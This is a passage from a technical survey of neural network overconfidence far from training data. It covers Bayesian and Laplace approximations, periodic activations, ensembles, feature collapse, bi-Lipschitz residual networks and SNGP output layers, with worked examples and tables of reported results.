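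When a classifier's scores are constant far from the data, its confidence is constant too, but nothing makes that confidence reflect the lack of data. For example, if the score difference is 4 tanh(x) and the training data lie near −1 and 1, confidence is 95.5% at the data and rises to 98.2% far away. In a test of binary classifiers, *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) reports that switching to tanh made the average class probability settle at around 0.8, instead of 1, at distances up to 1,000. On one of the two data sets, the estimates also varied wildly with direction.

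GELU is also analytic, but far from zero it behaves like ReLU, since GELU(z) is almost exactly z for large positive z and almost exactly 0 for large negative z. Scores therefore grow linearly along a typical ray, and confidence again tends to 1. We can't tell from differentiability which of these limits a network will have, and neither limit is the uniform prediction.

Normalisation layers can bound the scores too. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* that layer normalisation, which rescales each feature vector to a standard size, keeps all later values bounded, so confidence cannot tend to 1. Batch normalisation uses fixed statistics from the training data and gives no such bound. Even with bounded scores, confidence can still be very high. With two classes, a score lead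 of 10 gives 99.995% confidence.

### Gaussian weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, and its prediction averages over that distribution. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed the two-class case with Gaussian weights. They used the probit approximation: if the score difference has mean m and variance v, the averaged probability is about

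σ( m / √(1 + πv/8) ).

For a single input x and a score difference wx, where w has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, m = x and v = x². As x grows, the fraction tends to √(8/π) ≈ 1.60, so the confidence tends to σ(1.60) ≈ 0.83.

When x is very large, so is the magnitude of wx for almost every value of w, and the resulting probability is practically 0 or 1. The average therefore approaches the probability that w is positive, which is 0.84 for this distribution. Moving x further out cannot change the sign of w, so confidence barely changes with distance beyond this point.

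The limit also depends on how well the data determine w, wherever those data lie. If more observations narrowed the standard deviation of w to 0.2, the approximate limit would be 0.9997. For a Gaussian distribution on the last layer's weights only, with mean μ and covariance Σ, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the confidence in the limit is at most

σ( ‖μ‖ / √(π λ/8) ),

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. This is always below 1 if λ is positive, but it can be very close to 1.

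The experiments used a Laplace approximation, which puts a Gaussian distribution over the weights, with the trained weights as the mean and a covariance derived from the curvature of the training objective there. On noise images multiplied by 100, ordinary two-class networks had average confidences of 98.8% to 100%. Applying the approximation to the last layer lowered these to between 50.6% and 67.5%. With ten classes and a factor of 2,000, the last-layer approximation lowered average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% for the CIFAR-10 network, but only from 100% to 99.9% for the digits network. Applying it to all layers lowered the digits network's confidence to 55.6%. The last-layer approximation evidently helps in many cases, but the size of the benefit is hard to predict from the theorem.

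### Adding infinitely many features

Confidence settles at a constant because the mean score and the standard deviation both grow linearly with x. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, make the standard deviation grow faster by adding a random function to each score. This function is built from infinitely many ReLU features whose corners lie all along the axis, so more of them are active the further out x is. The function has mean zero and, in one dimension, variance s²|x|³/3, where s sets its strength.

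The table continues the example with s = 1.

| x | Fixed weight, w = 1 | Gaussian weight | Gaussian weight and added features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.52 |

With the added features, the confidence peaks and then declines towards one half, because m/√v now shrinks as 1/√x. For a ReLU network with C classes, Kristiadi and colleagues prove, under the same kind of approximation, that every class probability tends to 1/C along every ray. Adding the features to a trained network requires no retraining and does not change its mean scores.

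The extra variance depends on distance from the origin, though, so the researchers centred the data there to keep the variance negligible near the data. This means it is also negligible at the centre when the centre is an empty gap. Because the variance grows slowly near the data, they also added similar features to the hidden layers. They then set a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and measured the share of unfamiliar images it accepted. For digits, this share fell from 24.8% to 3.9%. For CIFAR-10, it fell only from 29.8% to 29.6%. Tuning the strength of the extra variance on noise images lowered the CIFAR-10 share to 24.2% but made calibration somewhat worse.

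### Infinitely wide networks and stationary activations

A network with one infinitely wide hidden layer and independent random weights is a Gaussian process, and the activation function determines its kernel. If the hidden units are ReLUs without biases and the first-layer weights have standard deviation γ, the prior variance at x is γ²‖x‖²/2. This variance grows with distance from the origin, whether or not there are data nearby.

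This process does not prevent overconfidence far from the data. ReLU(αz) equals α ReLU(z) for positive α, so every random function from the process satisfies f(αx) = αf(x). A single noise-free observation at x therefore fixes the function along the whole ray through x, and the posterior variance there is zero at any distance. In a two-class problem, the sign of f never changes along the ray, so confidence has the same kind of limit as in the example with wx. With biases, f(αx) = αf(x) no longer holds exactly, but the variance still grows only as α², which Kristiadi and colleagues identify in their second paper as too slow to guarantee uniform predictions.

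Other activation functions give kernels closer to the stationary ones. Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020), in *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning*, worked backwards from the Matérn kernel to the activation

step(z) · z^(ν − 1/2) · exp(−√(2ν) z/l),

up to a constant, where step(z) is 1 for positive z and 0 otherwise. The infinitely wide network then has a Matérn kernel multiplied by the envelope exp(−‖x‖²/(2c²)) at each of the two inputs, where c depends on the lengthscale and the spread of the biases. The prior variance is therefore proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/c²), and at a distance of 3c from the origin it has fallen to about one ten-thousandth of its central value. For a classifier this is fairly harmless, since scores near zero give nearly equal probabilities. For regression it is a serious fault, because the model becomes certain that the function is zero.

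Periodic activations remove the envelope. Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021), in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity*, use √2 sin(wx + b), with b uniform between −π and π. Averaging the product of two such units over b gives

average of 2 sin(wx + b) sin(wx′ + b) = cos( w(x − x′) ),

which depends only on the difference between the inputs. The distribution of w then plays the part of the spectral density. Gaussian weights produce the Gaussian kernel, and Student-t weights with 2ν degrees of freedom produce the Matérn kernel with parameter ν. Far from a fixed data set, the infinitely wide model returns to its prior, with constant variance and, for a zero prior mean, equal class probabilities.

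The result is exact only for one infinitely wide layer. With K hidden units whose frequencies and phases are fixed, enough data determine all K output weights, so the variance becomes small at every input, even far from the data. Uncertainty about the frequencies and phases can prevent this, but it is hard to compute. Meronen and colleagues found that two fast approximations often misjudged the uncertainty in the phases and needed many hidden units to compensate, while a more accurate sampling method worked with 30 hidden units.

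They changed only the last hidden layer of their deep networks, so the kernel is stationary in the features but not in the inputs. One can also train activations to imitate a chosen Gaussian process, but *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes that a match over a limited range of inputs does not guarantee a match far outside that range. That paper also uses periodic activations to address this problem.

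### Ensembles far from the data

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained from different random starting points. If the members are ReLU classifiers, the theorem of Hein and colleagues applies to each of them, so each eventually gives one class a probability of 1. The ensemble's probability for a class is then the fraction of members that predict it. If five members split three to two, the ensemble gives 60% and 40% at every sufficiently distant point on the ray, and if all five agree, it gives 100%.

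Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, prove that the usual uncertainty scores converge to fixed values as one input feature grows without limit. These scores include the variance between ensemble members, the entropy of the average prediction, and the mutual information between the prediction and the weights. The theorem also covers Monte Carlo dropout, which produces several predictions by switching off random units. It assumes that, in the final region, every class score depends on every feature. The fixed value may be high, so an ensemble can still flag a distant input, but only if its members happen to disagree there. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) adds that the output probabilities also become less and less sensitive to small changes in the input.

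The softmax removes the dependence on distance. A regression ensemble of ReLU networks, which has no softmax, does respond to distance far from its data. Each member's output becomes a straight line far along the ray, so if the members' slopes differ, their variance grows as α².

*Calibrated and uncertain?* tested classification ensembles with tanh on two data sets. On one, uncertainty did not clearly rise with distance from the training data. On the other, it rose markedly with distance when the ensemble was trained on 1,000 or more examples, but the class probabilities still did not reach 0.5.

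### An extra class for unfamiliar inputs

Some classifiers have an additional class for unfamiliar inputs and train it on images from other sources. If its score is linear in the features, the theorem of Hein and colleagues still applies, and any of the classes may win far away. Rashid and colleagues give the extra class a score that grows faster:

z_extra = w₁φ₁(x)² + … + w_Dφ_D(x)² + b, with every w_i positive.

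The other scores remain linear in φ. For any network, the probability of an original class provably cannot tend to 1 along a ray. For ReLU networks, under a mild condition on the final region, the extra class's probability provably tends to 1 in almost every direction. The classifier needs only the auxiliary images, not a distribution over weights or a model of the input distribution.

The trained weights determine how far out the extra class becomes the most probable. Suppose there is one feature, g, and an original class has score 5g while the extra class has score 0.1g² − 10. The original class has the higher score until g reaches about 52, and its probability is close to 100% for most of that range. Like the added random functions, the squared score grows with distance from an origin, in this case the origin of the feature space. Whether the squared score detects unfamiliar inputs closer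 to the data depends on the auxiliary images.

### Weight priors that widen with distance

Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors*, put nearest-point distance into the prior for the weights. When the model predicts at x, each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation

s₀ + c · (distance from φ(x) to the nearest φ(x_i)),

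where φ comes from the last hidden layer of the trained network. At a training input the distance is zero and the prior is the ordinary one, so training does not change. For a new input, one reweights samples from the ordinary posterior. The researchers choose c so that predictions on misclassified validation examples come close to uniform, since those examples tend to lie far from the training data.

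This construction guarantees that the prior widens with distance, but that has a limited effect on the posterior. The posterior is proportional to the likelihood of the training data times the prior, so as the distance grows and the prior becomes flat, only the likelihood remains. Suppose the training data contribute a precision (inverse variance) of 3 to a single weight and the ordinary prior contributes 1. The weight's posterior variance is then 1/4 at the training inputs and at most 1/3 however far away x is. If the data determine the weights well, the wider prior may hardly change predictions far away.

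The correction had mixed results. A network trained on pictures of clothing separated them from handwritten digits with an AUROC of 0.70 before the correction and 0.997 after. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.95. Detommaso and colleagues suggest that the correction helps most when the original posterior is overconfident. They leave open what happens when the network maps distinct inputs to nearly the same features, in which case an input far from all the data can have a distance of almost zero.

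## Keeping distances intact inside a network

Many uncertainty methods for neural networks compare feature vectors instead of raw inputs. These methods can work only if the feature map keeps enough information about how far apart the inputs were. Feature collapse occurs when the map sends distinct inputs, possibly far apart, to nearly the same feature vector.

No output layer can undo a complete collapse, because it must give inputs with identical features the same uncertainty. A partial collapse is also hard to repair. Suppose φ(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 0.001x₂) and the only training input is (0, 0). The output layer is a noise-free Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel and lengthscale l = 1. The input (0, 100) has features (0, 0.1) and therefore a variance of only 0.01. Shortening the lengthscale to 0.001 would raise this variance to 1, but it would also raise the variance to 1 at (0.01, 0), which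 is very close to the training input.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with two interlocking crescents of points in the plane, one for each class, and a separate cluster of unfamiliar points. A network with a Gaussian process output layer made confident predictions near the unfamiliar cluster because its features had collapsed. A network with spectral normalization and an ordinary linear output layer had better features but was still overconfident away from the data. Confidence dropped in those regions only when they combined spectral normalization with the Gaussian process layer.

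### Deep kernel learning

Deep kernel learning applies an ordinary kernel to a network's features, k(φ(x), φ(x′)), and trains the network's weights and the kernel parameters together. In *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn that unconstrained networks in such kernels can overfit, collapse features and make overconfident predictions, citing Ober and colleagues (2021), among others.

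The usual training objective helps to explain this. For n observed outputs y with prior mean zero and covariance matrix K (including noise), the log-likelihood is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ log det K − (n/2) log 2π.

The term −½ yᵀK⁻¹y measures how well the model fits the data. Suppose K = s²A and training also adjusts the scale s². The likelihood is highest at s² = yᵀA⁻¹y/n, where the data-fit term equals −n/2 for every network. With s² at this value, changing the network can raise the likelihood only by lowering log det K, for example by making the training outputs strongly correlated under the model.

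Take two training inputs with the same nonzero output, and let the noise variance be 1% of the prior variance. If their features have correlation ρ under the kernel, the log-likelihood at the best s² is

½ log( (1.01 + ρ) / (1.01 − ρ) ) + a constant.

Raising the correlation ρ between the two inputs from 0 to 0.99 multiplies the likelihood by 10. With an ordinary kernel, this requires a longer lengthscale, which would also raise the correlation between inputs with different outputs. A flexible network can move only these two inputs together, however far apart they were. The likelihood contains no term for inputs outside the training set, so it does not prevent the network from mapping unfamiliar inputs to the same place.

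Jiang and colleagues tested a deep kernel that predicts many related outputs, such as temperatures at thousands of locations. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood on held-out data, where lower is better.

| Data | No network | Network without spectral normalization | Network with spectral normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings | 1.15 | 4.11 | 0.81 |
| Robot arm | −0.34 | 0.11 | −0.49 |
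| Air temperature, random gaps | −1.55 | −1.40 | −1.56 |
| Air temperature, gaps in blocks | −1.47 | −0.90 | −1.50 |
| Sea temperature | −0.42 | −0.40 | −0.44 |

On all five data sets, the average score was worse with the unconstrained network than with no network. Its scores also varied more between runs, and for sea temperature the difference in averages was small compared with this variation. The scores measure how accurate the predictions are and how suitable their error bars are, but not whether the variance rises with distance.

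### Bounds in both directions

A bi-Lipschitz map has a lower bound on distances as well as the upper bound of a Lipschitz map. For some positive numbers L₁ and L₂, every pair of inputs must satisfy

L₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ ‖x − x′‖.

The lower bound rules out feature collapse. The upper bound prevents the network from magnifying slight changes, such as camera noise, until a familiar image looks unfamiliar.

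Their effect on uncertainty is easy to calculate for a Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel and one noise-free training input. At input distance d, the variance must satisfy

1 − exp(−L₁²d²/l²) ≤ V ≤ 1 − exp(−L₂²d²/l²).

With L₁ = 0.5 and L₂ = 2, the variance at a distance of one lengthscale can be anything from 0.22 to 0.98. The bounds guarantee a higher variance for the more distant of two inputs only if it is more than L₂/L₁ = 4 times as far away as the other. A bi-Lipschitz feature map therefore does not guarantee that the model is distance-aware in the strict sense, even with a Gaussian process on top.

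Residual networks offer a way to obtain both bounds. Each of their blocks adds a correction, or branch, to its input: h(x) = x + g(x). If g has Lipschitz constant a, the triangle inequality gives

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≥ (1 − a) ‖x − x′‖,

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ + ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + a) ‖x − x′‖.

When a is below 1, the block cannot map two different inputs to the same output. The factors multiply across blocks, as Liu and colleagues state for networks whose input and feature vectors have the same dimension. The table shows the result for ten blocks.

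| Lipschitz constant a of each branch | Smallest factor | Largest factor | Largest divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 613 | 6 × 10¹² |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 58 | 59,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.2 |

With a = 0.9, the guarantee barely constrains distances. Two inputs at distance 1 could have features anywhere from a ten-billionth to 613 apart. Setting g(x) = −0.9x in every block gives the smallest distance, and g(x) = 0.9x gives the largest. A trained network will probably distort distances much less, but this doesn't follow from the bound on a.

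A small a makes the guarantee informative but keeps each block close to the identity map, which limits what the network can learn. This limit is sometimes acceptable. On the brain recordings, Jiang and colleagues got their best result with a bound of 0.005 per layer, which over five residual layers would preserve distances to within about 2.5%. Image classifiers usually have much looser bounds. If a is 1 or more, there is no guarantee, because g(x) = −x has Lipschitz constant 1 and makes h(x) = 0 for every input.

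### Why most image classifiers cannot meet the condition

Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that the residual-block argument does not apply to the image classifiers researchers had used it to explain. Those networks typically used spectral normalization bounds between 3 and 6. They also reduced the dimension of their inputs, and no map from n-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one can be bi-Lipschitz.

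A bi-Lipschitz map cannot take n-dimensional space into a space of lower dimension m. Such a map would be continuous and would never send two inputs to the same point, so appending n − m zeros to its output would give a continuous one-to-one map from n-dimensional space into itself. Brouwer proved in 1911 that the image of any map of this kind contains a small n-dimensional ball around each of its points. But the appended zeros confine the image to an m-dimensional subspace, which contains no such ball.

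For a differentiable network, one can also construct distant inputs with nearly identical features. At any input, the derivative of the feature map is an m × n matrix, so at least n − m independent directions leave the features unchanged to first order. A step of length ε in such a direction changes the features by about ε². Taking C/ε such steps that do not cancel out moves the input by a distance of order C but changes the features by only about Cε, which can be arbitrarily small. For example, the function x₁² + x₂² stays constant as the input moves around a circle centered at the origin.

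A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and the Wide ResNet, a common classifier for these images, reduces them to 640 features. So for any image, small changes in at least 2,432 independent directions leave the features the same to first order.

Liu and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that a network cannot strictly preserve distances in practice, but they say it can preserve them approximately even when it greatly reduces the dimension. This is compatible with the theorem, which covers all inputs in the full space, because a map may still preserve distances within a smaller set, such as a surface that contains the natural images. For example, projecting the plane onto the horizontal axis preserves all distances along that axis. But unfamiliar inputs may lie off the surface, where the map can still collapse distances.

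### Low-frequency differences

Smith and colleagues proposed another explanation for these networks' good results. Image networks typically reduce resolution with strided convolutions. A convolution with stride 2 is an ordinary convolution followed by decimation, which here keeps every second pixel in each direction. Decimation can make different signals identical. For example, the rows 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1, 1, 1, 1 both become 1, 1. But it preserves slow variations across the image, and if a filter first removes the frequencies too high for the new resolution, decimation leaves all the lower ones unchanged.

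It therefore matters whether the residual blocks preserve low-frequency differences until decimation. Let H be the filter that keeps only the frequencies that survive. Smith and colleagues state that a block whose branch has Lipschitz constant a below 1 satisfies

‖H(h(x)) − H(h(x′))‖ ≥ (1 − a) ‖H(x) − H(x′)‖,

provided that low frequencies dominate the difference between the two inputs of each ReLU. This means that the low-frequency band contains more of the difference than any other band of the same width.

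In the branch, a convolution multiplies each frequency by a number without mixing frequencies, while ReLU multiplies the image by a mask of zeros and ones, which spreads each frequency over others. If most of the difference is at low frequencies, this spreading should not increase the low-frequency part. The branch then shrinks low-frequency differences, and the bound follows from the triangle inequality.

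The condition is not sufficient, however. For a counterexample, let x = (2.1, 2.1, 2.1, −1.9) and x′ = (1, 1, 1, −1) be two rows of four pixels. The frequency components of their difference have sizes 2.4, 2, 2 and 2, so the lowest frequency, which corresponds to the average, dominates. Let g(x) = −(8/11) ReLU(x), whose Lipschitz constant is 0.73. The averages of x and x′ are 1.1 and 0.5, but x + g(x) and x′ + g(x′) both have an average of −0.045. A network that reduced each row to its average after this step would therefore map both inputs to the same value. The proof fails in this case because it uses only the sizes of the frequency components and ignores whether the components reinforce or cancel one another.

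The low-frequency account therefore depends on measurements. Smith and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, adding filters before decimation. They then counted how often each branch shrank the low-frequency distance between pairs of real images. With branch constants below 1, the distance shrank for every tested pair in every block. With looser bounds or none, the share of pairs whose distance shrank fell to between 55% and 69% in the first block of the digits network and was at least 85% in the clothing network. For CIFAR-10, it was 100% at every setting, even without spectral normalization.

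Low frequencies dominated in only 66% to 86% of the original images, and in some hidden layers the share was below 20%. Shrinkage was therefore much more common than the stated condition.

These results support the idea that residual networks preserve some low-frequency distance between natural images. They do less to explain why spectral normalization would help, since the CIFAR-10 network without it behaved the same way. That network also had the highest average scores for detecting unfamiliar images. The test checks only whether the branch shrinks a distance, not by how much. A branch that multiplied every difference by −0.999 would pass, but the block would keep only a thousandth of the original distance.

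### Searching for collapsed images

Smith and colleagues also searched directly for distant images with similar features. Starting from an image x₀, they repeatedly drew a random direction, removed the part that would change the feature distance ‖φ(x) − φ(x₀)‖ according to the gradient, and took a small step along what remained. This needs only one gradient per step, whereas finding all the directions that leave the features unchanged would require the full derivative matrix. The errors from finite steps accumulate, so the features still drift somewhat.

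The table gives the average change in the features of CIFAR-10 images after the search had moved each image by about 4.5.

| Network | Any frequencies | High frequencies only | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch constant 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Spectral normalization bound 3 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| No spectral normalization | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

Spectral normalization made collapse harder to find. The tightest constraint increased the change in the features by about a third. But the raw distances are hard to compare between networks, because multiplying all of a network's features by a constant would multiply the distances too.

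According to the low-frequency account, low-frequency changes should move the features most, but in all three networks these changes moved the features least. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the condition failing in hidden layers, where low frequencies may not dominate the difference even if they do at the input. To test this, they filtered out high frequencies after every residual block. The search no longer found low-frequency changes that left the features nearly the same, but the filters greatly reduced accuracy.

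### Other ways to constrain a network

Spectral normalization limits the largest singular value of each weight matrix. In a network without skip connections, this provides only the upper bound, so it does not prevent collapse. In a residual network, the term x in x + g(x) provides the lower bound.

Rosca and colleagues compared spectral normalization with a gradient penalty on the same kind of two-crescent data, using a four-layer network without skip connections. The spectrally normalized network lost a lot of accuracy. They also measured the steepest slope within small neighbourhoods across the plane. Spectral normalization reduced the slope everywhere, while the gradient penalty acted mainly around the training data. The penalty also constrained individual layers much less, because it applies to the network as a whole.

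How much a Lipschitz bound reduces accuracy depends on the scale of the inputs, because if we multiply all inputs by 10, the same classifier needs only a tenth of the slope. The network fitted the crescents much better when Rosca and colleagues raised the permitted Lipschitz constant from 1 to 10, or rescaled the data instead.

A gradient penalty can also discourage slopes that are too small, by pulling the gradient's norm towards a positive target K. This prevents a single-output function from becoming constant near the data, but it does not prevent collapse. For example, the function Kx₁ has gradient norm K everywhere on the plane but does not depend on x₂.

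Invertible networks avoid the loss of dimension. If every branch g has a Lipschitz constant a below 1 and no layer reduces the resolution, one can recover a block's input from its output z by starting with x = z and repeatedly replacing x with z − g(x). Each step multiplies the error by at most a, so with a = 0.9 each additional correct digit takes up to 22 steps. Smith and colleagues consider such networks impractical for images much larger than those in CIFAR-10. Invertibility alone also doesn't prevent distances from shrinking drastically, since multiplying every input by 10⁻¹⁰ is an invertible operation.

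A simpler remedy is to append the raw input to the features, as *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) does in one of its designs. With φ(x) = [f(x), x],

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² + ‖x − x′‖² ≥ ‖x − x′‖².

The lower constant is therefore 1 for any network f, and if f has Lipschitz constant K, the upper constant is at most √(1 + K²). Smith and colleagues' theorem does not apply because the combined vector has more dimensions than the input. The same paper also assumes that spectral normalization alone makes a network bi-Lipschitz. This is not always true, but appending the input supplies the missing lower bound.

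The paper gives a lower bound on the epistemic variance φ(x)ᵀSφ(x) of a network with a linear output layer whose weights have covariance S. Let d be the distance from x to the nearest training input, R the largest norm of any training feature vector, c₁ the lower bi-Lipschitz constant of φ, and λ the smallest eigenvalue of S. Since ‖φ(x)‖ is at least c₁d − R, the variance is at least λ(c₁d − R)² once d exceeds R/c₁. With c₁ = 1 and R = 10, the bound gives no information within a distance of 10 from the data, and at a distance of 20 it equals 100λ.

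Appending the input is less attractive for images. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image would add 150,528 features, and their covariance matrix would have about 23 billion entries. Distances between the added features would also be pixel distances, which correspond poorly to differences in meaning.

### Penalising small singular values

Venkataramanan and Denzler (2025), in *Distance-informed Neural Processes*, add a loss that pushes up the smallest singular value of each weight matrix as well as pushing down the largest:

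sum over layers of max(0, λ₁ − σ_min)² + max(0, σ_max − λ₂)².

The loss is zero when all singular values lie between λ₁ and λ₂. The approach estimates σ_min and σ_max with five to ten iterations of a numerical method, which requires much less computation than finding all the singular values. It also requires activation functions that never become flat, such as leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of setting them to zero. The lower bound depends on that number. With the common choice of 0.01 and three layers, the activations alone can shrink a distance by a factor of a million.

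The loss cannot prevent the collapse caused by reducing dimension. The matrix with the single row (1, 0) has one singular value, equal to 1, so its loss is zero if λ₁ ≤ 1 ≤ λ₂, but it discards x₂. The loss prevents a layer from discarding more directions than its shape requires, but a layer with fewer outputs than inputs must still discard some.

Venkataramanan and Denzler compared several constraints in their model, a neural process, which learns to predict a function from example points. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with image features from VGG-16, a network without skip connections, and used CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) measures how well the model separated the two datasets (higher is better).

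| Constraint | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 0.042 | 87.9 |
| Gradient penalty with a target slope | 90.9% | 0.032 | 88.9 |
| Weight matrices close to orthogonal | 91.0% | 0.034 | 88.6 |
| Upper limit on singular values | 91.4% | 0.015 | 89.7 |
| Upper and lower limits | 92.0% | 0.011 | 90.6 |

Limiting the singular values from both above and below gave the best uncertainty scores with almost no loss of accuracy. But the upper limit alone gave about two thirds of the improvement in AUPR and most of the improvement in calibration. Since an upper limit does not prevent collapse, much of the benefit probably came from something else, such as less overfitting.

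### Attention layers

Standard self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so the residual-block guarantee does not cover transformers that use it, even if every weight matrix has a small spectral norm. For example, take a sequence of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and set every weight to 1. Attention replaces x₁ with the weighted average

p·x₁ + (1 − p)·x₂, where p = σ(x₁² − x₁x₂)

and σ is the logistic function. At x₁ = 0, the derivative of this average with respect to x₁ is 1/2 + x₂²/4. It equals 25.5 when x₂ = 10 and about 2,500 when x₂ = 100. Making the weights smaller only slows this growth.

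Layer normalization fixes the length of the vectors that enter attention, which makes attention's Lipschitz constant finite, but the constant may still be far too large. In a transformer with 768 features, each normalized vector has a length of about 28 before any learned rescaling, so a bound that grows as the square of this length is in the hundreds. Layer normalization can also collapse distinct inputs, because it maps x and 2x to practically the same vector. The skip connection around it still carries the original x, but without a bound on the branch, the difference may still be lost.

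Liu and colleagues nevertheless list transformers among the residual models suited to spectral normalization, and they apply their method to BERT, a transformer for text. Any benefit for transformers needs support from experiments, because the theorem does not establish one.

Attention can also lose distance information when its inputs preserve distances perfectly. Venkataramanan and Denzler's model compares a new input with the example points through weights proportional to exp(−distance/√D), where D is the number of features. The formula divides the weights by their sum, so they always add up to 1 and cannot all tend to zero far from the examples, although the paper says they do. With examples at 0 and 1 and a single feature, every new input above 1 gives them weights of 0.27 and 0.73, whether it lies at 2 or at 1,000, so the weights cannot show that an input is far away.

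### Reading features from an earlier layer

An alternative to preventing collapse is to find a layer that it has not yet reached. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, do this for already trained classifiers. They attach a new probabilistic output layer to an earlier layer and leave the original network unchanged.

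The choice of layer relies on a related phenomenon called neural collapse. When training continues after a classifier has fitted its training data, the feature vectors of each class tend to gather around a single point, and these points tend to spread as far apart as possible. Neural collapse concerns training examples of the same class, whereas feature collapse can affect any distinct inputs. The two overlap when a network discards all differences within a class.

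For each layer, Jimenez and Katzfuss compute the share of the features' total variance that lies within classes. They treat a share below 0.2 as a sign of collapse. They also classify new images by choosing the class with the nearest average feature vector, and measure the accuracy. The best layer is the one with the highest accuracy among those with a share above 0.2. Such layers can be very large (one had 131,072 numbers per image), so the method compresses the features before the new output layer uses them.

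In a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalization delayed collapse until the final layer. Without it, collapse came earlier, but some layers before that point already classified images about as accurately as the final layer. The same pattern appeared in an artificial example where the label depended only on the sign of x₁. With a tight spectral bound, two inputs that differed only in x₂ could still be told apart by their final-layer features. With a loose bound, they could be told apart at an earlier layer but not at the final one.

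The within-class share uses only training data, so it can show that a layer has lost variation present in that data, but not that the layer ignores directions in which only unfamiliar inputs vary.

The benefit varied with the network. With VGG-16 trained on clear and ambiguous digits, using an earlier layer raised the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing from 0.93 to 1.00. A residual network already scored 0.99, and neither spectral normalization nor an earlier layer improved on that. For a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the earlier layer lowered calibration error from 0.023 to 0.005, while retraining with spectral normalization left it at 0.022. Accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.8%. However, the version with the earlier layer also had a new Bayesian output layer, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the features.

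## Output layers that respond to distance

Even if a network's features preserve distances, an ordinary linear output layer does not account for how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. The best-known replacement is the approximate Gaussian process used in the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020. SNGP puts this layer on top of a residual network with spectral normalization. Each prediction takes only one pass through the network, compared with ten for an ensemble of ten networks.

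### How SNGP works

An exact Gaussian process for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would need a matrix with 2.5 billion entries, and solving a linear system with it takes time proportional to the cube of the number of images. SNGP avoids this matrix by approximating the Gaussian kernel with a fixed number D of random features, usually 1,024. The network first turns the input x into a hidden vector h, and the output layer then computes

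φ(h) = √(2/D) · cos(Wh + b).

The entries of the matrix W come from a standard normal distribution, and those of b from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2π. SNGP draws both once and never trains them. These random Fourier features work for the same reason as the periodic activations of Meronen and colleagues. Averaging over W and b gives

average of φ(h)ᵀφ(h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2),

the Gaussian kernel with lengthscale 1. To give the process an amplitude s, one multiplies φ by s.

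The score for class k is z_k = β_kᵀφ(h), and ordinary gradient descent trains the output weights β_k together with the rest of the network. Given the hidden vectors, this is a linear model with D weights per class, so its uncertainty is easy to approximate. During the last pass through the training data, SNGP adds up a precision matrix (an inverse covariance matrix) for each class,

P = I + Σ p_i(1 − p_i) φ(h_i)φ(h_i)ᵀ,

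where p_i is the probability that the model gives this class for training example i. Each batch of data contributes its own terms, so the computer never has to hold them all at once. Strictly, the hidden layers should stay frozen during this pass, but Liu and colleagues found that continuing to train them made no significant difference.

For a test input, the variance of the score is

v = φ(h)ᵀ P⁻¹ φ(h).

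SNGP then divides the class scores by √(1 + πv/8) before applying the softmax, the same approximation that Kristiadi and colleagues used for Gaussian weights. Suppose one of ten scores exceeds each of the others by 5, which gives a confidence of 94% without the division. With it, the confidence is 88% if v = 1, 51% if v = 10 and 20% if v = 100.

This variance cannot exceed about s², because φ(h) has a length of about s. It therefore cannot be proportional to the distance from the training data in the hidden space, although Liu and colleagues describe it that way. With s = 1, the adjustment in the example could never reduce the confidence below about 88%. They recommend choosing s by the likelihood of held-out data from the training distribution. This can improve calibration on familiar inputs, but it doesn't directly show how large the variance should be on unfamiliar ones.

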